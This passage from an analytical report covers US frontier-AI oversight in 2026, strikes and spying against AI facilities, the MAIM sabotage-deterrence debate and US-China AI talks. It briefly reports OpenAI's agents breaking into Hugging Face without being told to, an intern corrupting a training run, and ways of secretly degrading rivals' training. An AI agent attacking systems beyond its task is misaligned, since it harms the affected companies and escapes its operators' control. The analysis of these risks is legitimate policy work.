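The Trump administration began to hold back American models within weeks of Anthropic announcing Mythos. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that led to a federal framework for reviewing frontier models. That month the government also ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Yet the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) described the June order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and keep America "the global leader in AI innovation".

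The framework is voluntary and was still unpublished in September. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asks Trump to release it and objects to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to new models. A developer may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review by a government that has just taken a competitor's product off the market. Because the criteria are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply the same standard to every company.

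A government that put speed above everything would not have stopped two of its country's best models for weeks, so these interventions are good evidence against the simple view that states cut corners. But the danger to the United States itself was unusually direct, because Mythos could find and exploit flaws in software that American companies and agencies use. A country should be least inclined to free-ride when it expects to suffer most of the damage itself.

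Officials have not always intervened on the side of caution. The National (2026) contrasts the White House's commitment to deregulation with its treatment of Anthropic, which refused to remove protections from its technology under pressure. In May the Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks. A government can thus want to limit the public's use of a model much more strictly than its own forces' use.

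### The White House accord

On 29 September, 16 days after Trump played down the need for restraint, he and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, a developer that follows it will have four layers of oversight:

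- **Internal controls** monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and any attempt to break into other systems.
- **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
- **An external auditor or evaluator** assesses the controls independently.
- **A committee of independent board members** receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company acts on them.

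The two-page accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

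Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that a White House task force on AI formally adopted its charter in October. On 3 December its members met the companies and agreed on dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, gives 31 December 2026 as the deadline for forming the internal team and hiring the external auditor. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same day, which is a weaker promise.

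None of these deadlines had arrived by 5 December, so the accord doesn't yet show whether the companies will do what they agreed to. Hiring an auditor is also much easier than acting on an audit that finds problems. The voluntary promises that companies made to Biden are a discouraging precedent, since researchers later found public evidence for only about half of what the companies had promised.

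Still, six competitors accepted the same oversight at the same time, as the corner-cutting explanation predicts they would if the burden fell on all of them. But they gave up little speed, because the accord does not limit how fast they train new models. Trump could therefore sign it without withdrawing anything he had said about China.

### Which measures are binding?

The binding rules come from the states that the administration tried to stop. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), New York's law will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and give them 72 hours to report a critical incident. Illinois has the first state requirement for annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's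 *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

| Measure | Status on 5 December 2026 | Binding on developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order | Revoked in January 2025 | Its reporting duty was |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws | Rejected by the Senate in July 2025 | No |
| Federal review of new models | In use, with unpublished terms | Officially voluntary |
| White House accord | Signed, with first deadlines on 31 December | No |
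| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Yes |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Yes |
| Three main proposals in Congress | Not law | Would be, to different degrees |

Binding rules can still be weak. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the law covers. If a developer expects a month's delay to cost more than $1 million, the fine alone would not slow it down. It would also have to fear bad publicity or later penalties.

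The proposals in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the federal government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It is the only one of these American measures aimed directly at speed.

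Race talk may not be why Congress has failed to pass a federal law. Superville and Tang note that even narrow attempts to regulate technology have failed in Congress over the years. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that he wanted "some guardrails" but also feared losing America's edge over China. That fear gives legislators another reason to delay, though they would likely have delayed anyway.

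### Speed at home or denial abroad?

Biden's officials used race language mainly to justify denying China chips, while Trump's officials in 2025 used it mainly to justify faster AI development at home. Axios reporters, quoted by Transformer, found that every background conversation with Biden's senior advisers came back to China. Those advisers built the first chip controls and also required safety reports from American developers. Trump's officials repealed the reporting requirement and fought state laws, but let China buy better chips.

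The pattern changed again in 2026, when officials held back American models from June and tightened the chip rules in November, although Trump was still saying that whoever wins AI wins. It is therefore hard to predict which policy will follow from a politician's talk of a race. It is easier to predict what the administration will resist, because Trump and his advisers have consistently used such talk to argue against binding federal safety rules.

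The evidence that governments cut corners to stay ahead is therefore moderate for the United States in 2025 and weaker afterwards. By revoking the order and attacking state laws, US officials reduced safety duties or tried to, and they gave competition with China as a reason. But general opposition to regulation would have pushed them in the same direction. They also became more cautious in 2026, when the danger was easier to see, although China was no further behind.

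## Why has no state openly attacked a rival's AI programme?

States at war have bombed data centres and a university's AI centre. But no government is publicly known to have attacked a frontier developer's laboratory or training site, and none has announced an attack meant to stop a rival's AI progress. The two best-documented strikes on AI-related buildings were part of Iran's 2026 war with the United States and Israel.

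### Strikes on data centres and universities

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes this as the first use of physical force against public cloud infrastructure, the shared computing that businesses rent. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran had hit the Bahrain site deliberately, to find out how such centres supported its enemies' military and intelligence work.

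AI may have played a part in Iran's choice. Several news organisations reported that the American military was using Claude, which runs on Amazon's cloud, to assess intelligence and identify targets in Iran. But attacking AI that an enemy is already using in a war is different from trying to stop it from developing more powerful AI. RUSI's analysts also think it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether these buildings did any military work. They suggest that Iran wanted to harm America's Gulf allies, disrupt or learn about military systems, and make ordinary people feel the effects of the war. They don't mention slowing AI progress, though they say their list may be incomplete.

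The strikes could still slow AI development in the Gulf by frightening investors away. Abu Dhabi is the planned site of what would be the largest AI facility outside the United States. But Iran has no frontier developer that would benefit from the delay, so any lost investment looks more like economic punishment than a move in an AI race.

An attack in Tehran five weeks later is harder to classify, because it destroyed AI research. The president of Sharif University of Technology (2026) wrote in an open letter that a US-Israeli airstrike on 6 April had wrecked the university's computing centre, servers and decades of research data. Hearst (2026) reports in *How Iran's universities became a target of US-Israeli attacks* that staff there had spent two years training AI models in Persian. The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026) adds that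 the data centre supported Iran's AI platform. A student who worked at the centre told Hearst that it had no military connection and that such attacks seemed meant to set back Iranian science.

If the student is right, the strike was preventive in a broad sense. Israel gave a different reason, saying it would attack alleged military infrastructure inside universities. A week earlier it had justified striking a university run by Iran's Revolutionary Guards by claiming that the site did advanced weapons research, according to Arab News' *Israeli army says struck Tehran university run by Iran Guards* (2026). Sharif was also under American, European and British sanctions over alleged help with military and nuclear work, as The Boston Globe's *Iranians condemn strike on a top university* (2026) notes.

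The other targets make it unlikely that AI was the main concern. Attacks during the war also damaged a vaccine laboratory, a plasma and laser laboratory and a fertility clinic. Iran's science ministry said that at least 30 universities had come under fire, while a British academic society counted at least 16 damaged universities and research centres. Iran was also far from a decisive advantage in AI. The strike is therefore weak evidence of fear about AI, but it suggests that attacking an AI centre is not taboo once a war has begun.

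### Spying and sabotage at AI companies

The public record contains much more spying on rivals' AI work than sabotage of it. In 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from employees' discussions. The New York Times reported a year later that executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing AI trade secrets while he was setting up his own company in China.

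Successful spying can reduce the motive to attack. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an essay from the research group IAPS, Delaney notes that a country able to steal its rival's models may expect to keep up and see no need for force. A defender of deterrence by sabotage, replying online to another article by Delaney, counted theft as a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap. That definition is too broad, since the victim still has its model and can keep improving it.

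Spying and sabotage are harder to tell apart while an intrusion is under way. Someone with enough access to copy a model may also be able to corrupt it, so a government that finds an intruder in a laboratory can't be sure which the intruder planned. Spying to check on a rival's progress can also turn into stealing what is needed to match it.

Nobody has publicly established a case of state sabotage against a frontier developer. The closest candidate is from January 2025, when DeepSeek restricted new registrations a week after releasing R1 and blamed large-scale malicious attacks. A Chinese security company told state media that it had traced some of the attacks to American internet addresses. But attackers can route traffic through almost any country, so the addresses don't establish who was responsible. The disruption affected DeepSeek's public service, with no reported damage to its research.

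In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model. The company said its commercial products were unaffected, and no government was involved. But if an intern could disrupt training, so could someone working for a foreign state. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 also had no state behind it, since OpenAI's own agents were responsible.

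### Does the threat of sabotage already keep the peace?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states already have reason to fear sabotage if they try to dominate others through AI. A country with sole control of superintelligence could overpower everyone else, so its rivals would disable the project before it was finished. Knowing this, no country would openly try to gain such control. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war. A state might first secretly degrade a rival's training runs and, if that failed, damage its data centres.

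Nuclear deterrence relies on punishing an attacker afterwards, whereas MAIM relies on stopping an AI project in time. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say that MAIM therefore does not require retaliation, or even knowledge of who carried out the sabotage. They compare it with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They suggest an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help, as the trigger. They expect progress from there to superintelligence to take months or years, which would give a rival time to respond.

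There is little sign that this deterrent, the fear of foreign sabotage, has slowed anyone down. American developers have moved openly towards the capability that is supposed to provoke sabotage. OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in September 2026 that the company directs its research towards recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic's models were by then leading about a quarter of the company's research and development. Neither company has fully automated its research, so they may not yet have reached the point at which a rival would act. But no government has publicly threatened to sabotage them if they continue, and the pauses of 2026 followed accidents and dangerous hacking abilities.

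### Would the threat work if a state made it?

Critics doubt that anyone could say when an attack was justified. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney ask which step China would consider unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague threat can deter. American generals have indicated that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without specifying how devastating it would have to be, and no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. The comparison is imperfect because everyone regards an attack on a power grid as hostile, while most governments regard training a model as normal business, so a threat against it would be harder to believe.

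Poor intelligence is another difficulty. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. Senior American officials said that DeepSeek's R1 had surprised them. A government could also make the opposite mistake, such as sabotaging a national cloud-computing project that it wrongly took for a sprint to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. Even if so, a developer that expects to hide its progress has less to fear from the threat of sabotage.

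In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, Mazarr doubts that the United States or China could carry out the threat. He writes that neither can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think the targets are more exposed than this suggests, because the largest data centres are too big and hot to bury easily and the supply of advanced chips depends on a few vulnerable companies.

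The Gulf strikes provide evidence for both sides of this argument. Drones took whole data centres offline, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the Financial Times that knocking out some of the cooling equipment can be enough to do this. But Amazon advised its customers to move their work to other regions. A large training run is harder to move than a payment service because it needs thousands of chips linked closely together. Even so, an attacker would have to keep hitting new sites for as long as the rival could rebuild or relocate.

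The risk of escalation makes the threat even less credible. According to Wildeford and Delaney, American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer some risk of American dominance to a risk of nuclear war, and American officials who expected this could ignore the threat.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) also argue, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, that a state that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. Suppose that success is worth 10, the programme costs 1, and rivals stop it 80% of the time. Trying is then worth 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 on average, while giving up is worth zero. Sabotage alone would deter the attempt only if it succeeded more than 90% of the time. Otherwise the saboteur would have to threaten something besides the programme, which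 brings back the danger of a wider war.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that sabotage can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. The state would have to spend money on defences instead of research, and might choose less threatening methods. This is a reasonable argument that MAIM could slow a race, but it is weaker than the claim that no power dares to make a bid for AI dominance.

Delaney puts rough probabilities on three steps in the argument. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would act and delay American AI by at least six months. If it did, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25%, and the first two alone imply a 42% chance that China would cause such a delay. These estimates concern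 a future approach to superintelligence, so the absence of open attacks since 2022 is only weak evidence about whether they are right.

### Explanations for the quiet

If threats of sabotage aren't what has kept the peace, something else has. The main candidates lead to different expectations about what happens next.

| Why there has been no open attack | What to expect next |
|---|---|
| Leaders doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage | Calm lasts until something changes their minds, which could happen even if the gap stays the same |
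| The gap is too small to be worth fighting over | Pressure grows if one country pulls well ahead |
| An attack would cost too much | Nuclear powers avoid open strikes on each other even if the gap widens |
| Denial serves instead | Washington tightens controls first, and considers force only if they fail |
| States act in secret | Evidence appears later, in leaks, prosecutions or investigations of failed training runs |
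| Threats of sabotage work | Governments announce limits, and developers stop short of them |

Leaders' apparent beliefs fit the first explanation well. Mazarr writes that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. Most reports on Chinese official thinking suggest that Beijing sees a gradual contest, in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. Delaney writes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. These Chinese views match the government's public plans and its refusal of chips that Washington had approved.

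This calm could end suddenly. A government that had dismissed superintelligence might see a rival automate its research and conclude that it had only months to act. Mazarr thinks this is unlikely because AI will improve unevenly and in many small steps, so there will be no single moment when one side can impose its will. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues instead that the long period of uncertainty before AGI is the main danger, because it gives governments more time to misjudge each other. Both may be right, since slow progress removes the reason for a deliberate preventive war while leaving more time for a false alarm to start a war.

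The small gap is also a plausible reason for China's restraint. Its best models are only months behind, and a country that expects to catch up has little to gain from a war. But measuring the gap in months may understate the difference in power. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a developer able to automate its research could turn a short lead into an overwhelming one, in which case rivals would have much more reason to fear a gap of three or six months.

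The risk of retaliation would explain why the buildings hit in 2026 were in Iran and the Gulf, and none was in the United States or China. Iran has no nuclear weapons, and it hit American companies' property in neighbouring countries. The two sides were already at war, so neither had a special reason to spare AI facilities. Winter-Levy told the news site Rest of World that physical attacks on data centres will become more common as AI matters more. If he is right, most of them may provide little evidence about whether states attack to stop a rival's AI programme, because armies attack whatever helps their enemy fight.

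Denial can explain American restraint much better than Chinese restraint. The United States can withhold chips from China, which can restrict minerals but has no comparable control over American computing power. The explanation also fits poorly with the period when Washington was selling China better chips, because a government relying on denial instead of force should have been more alarmed when the denial weakened.

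Secret sabotage is impossible to rule out. Stuxnet damaged Iranian centrifuges for some time before outsiders discovered it, and corrupting a training run would leave less physical damage. But developers in both countries have kept releasing better models frequently, so any secret campaign has either been small or has failed.

The two best-supported explanations are that leaders doubt a rival will gain a decisive advantage and that they fear the consequences of an attack. These reinforce each other, because leaders who aren't sure they face a grave threat will not risk a nuclear war to remove it. It will be hard to tell which matters more while both lead to peace. A clearer test would be a government that became convinced its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage and still did nothing, since only fear of the consequences would then explain its restraint.

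### How much do four quiet years prove?

The absence of an open attack is only weak evidence against the preventive explanation. If that explanation implied a 10% chance each year that the United States or China would openly attack the other's AI programme, four years without an attack would have a probability of 0.9⁴, or 66%. If the alternative implied a 1% chance each year, the probability would be 0.99⁴, or 96%. The absence of an attack would then favour the alternative by about 1.5 to 1.

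The table repeats the calculation for other versions of the preventive explanation. The last column shows how confident someone should still be in each version if they began by thinking the two explanations equally likely.

| Yearly chance of attack under the preventive explanation | Chance of four quiet years | Odds in favour of the alternative | Remaining confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 92% | 1.04 to 1 | 49% |
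| 10% | 66% | 1.5 to 1 | 41% |
| 25% | 32% | 3 to 1 | 25% |
| 50% | 6% | 15 to 1 | 6% |

The absence of open attacks is strong evidence against the view that a rival's progress would soon provoke one, but very weak evidence against the view that an attack is possible but unlikely. Burdette and Demelash hold the second view. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect states to react much more strongly, but they expect fear of that reaction to prevent a bid for dominance, so their theory also predicts no attacks.

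The evidence would be weaker still if half of all attacks stayed secret, which would lower the odds in the 10% case from 1.5:1 to 1.2:1. If the motive only became serious in the fourth year, once AI was doing much of the work of AI research, the odds would fall to 1.1:1. When comparing a 10% yearly chance of attack with a 1% chance, it would take about 24 years without an open attack to reach odds of 10:1. Changes in what leaders believe, threaten and offer to trade are likely to be informative much sooner.

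### Making restraint believable

Proposals for avoiding a preventive attack disagree about whether AI programmes should be easy to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja want them to stay vulnerable. They recommend that states discuss their limits, agree on steps of escalation and avoid protecting data centres in ways that a rival could see as preparation for a bid for dominance. They expect inspections eventually to supplement spying and sabotage, with the threat of sabotage still enforcing any agreement. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* cites a more formal version from 2023, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international halt to frontier development, with member states willing to bomb a data centre that violated it. That plan assumes that outsiders could detect dangerous progress and interrupt it in time, which critics of MAIM doubt.

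RAND researchers would rather make an attack pointless. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. They would back the promise with better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and broad efforts to protect society from AI-enabled harm. He would also disperse, conceal and defend AI facilities. He argues that the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither side could disarm the other with a first strike, whereas MAIM would make first strikes a permanent policy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience and defences against AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it.

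Strong defences make an attack less likely to succeed, and so less appealing to a worried rival. But they could also let a country pursue superintelligence safe from attack, which gives the rival more to fear and perhaps a reason to strike before the defences are finished. Mazarr's promises and Hendrycks and Khoja's inspections are both meant to address this second effect, and the inspections would do more because they don't depend on trust.

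*Demonstrating Restraint* explains why the United States could not make a promise of restraint believable by making a large sacrifice. A government that secretly planned to dominate others would gain even more from avoiding a preventive war than a peaceful government would, so it would willingly make the same sacrifice.

An escrow arrangement is more promising. The United States would hand over valuable assets, recover them if it kept its word and forfeit them if it did not. This would not depend on voters punishing a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. But the assets would have to be worth more than whatever the country could gain by domination, which might be enormous.

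The government could also work through the models themselves. Developers already write specifications for how a model should behave, and these could require it to respect other countries' sovereignty. Such a rule would be a useful signal even if someone could get round it. For the rule to be a guarantee, models would have to refuse reliably to break it, and nobody yet knows how to make them do that. Each model would also have to refuse to help build a successor without the same limit, which could make it harder to correct a model with faulty goals. Rivals would need proof that no one had altered the models and that no secret ones existed. Even then, a model might help with harmless-looking scientific research that led to a decisive weapon.

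Several of these measures together might be enough for a government that is unsure of America's lead or intentions, and most governments probably are. Delaney points out that research on verification is worth doing whichever camp is right, because every kind of agreement would need verification.

### What the talks of 2026 settled

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk about AI, but to little else that outsiders can check. Axios reported that the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents after a summit in September 2026. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under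 human control".

Treasury Secretary Bessent described a more specific result, that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included this. Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed in 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so Bessent's version would extend that principle to other military decisions if Beijing confirmed it.

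The incident channel could be more useful than the statements of principle. The Hugging Face break-in showed that AI agents can attack another company without being told to. If American agents did the same to a Chinese developer, Beijing might take it for state sabotage, and a quick explanation through the channel could prevent retaliation. That would reduce the danger of misjudgement that worries Kreps.

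It would not address a deliberate preventive attack. None of these public accounts mentions limits on computing power, inspections of data centres or a promise not to sabotage each other's programmes. A government that feared its rival's future strength would want at least one of these. The agenda therefore suggests that neither leader yet feels that fear strongly, or that neither expects the other to accept such terms.
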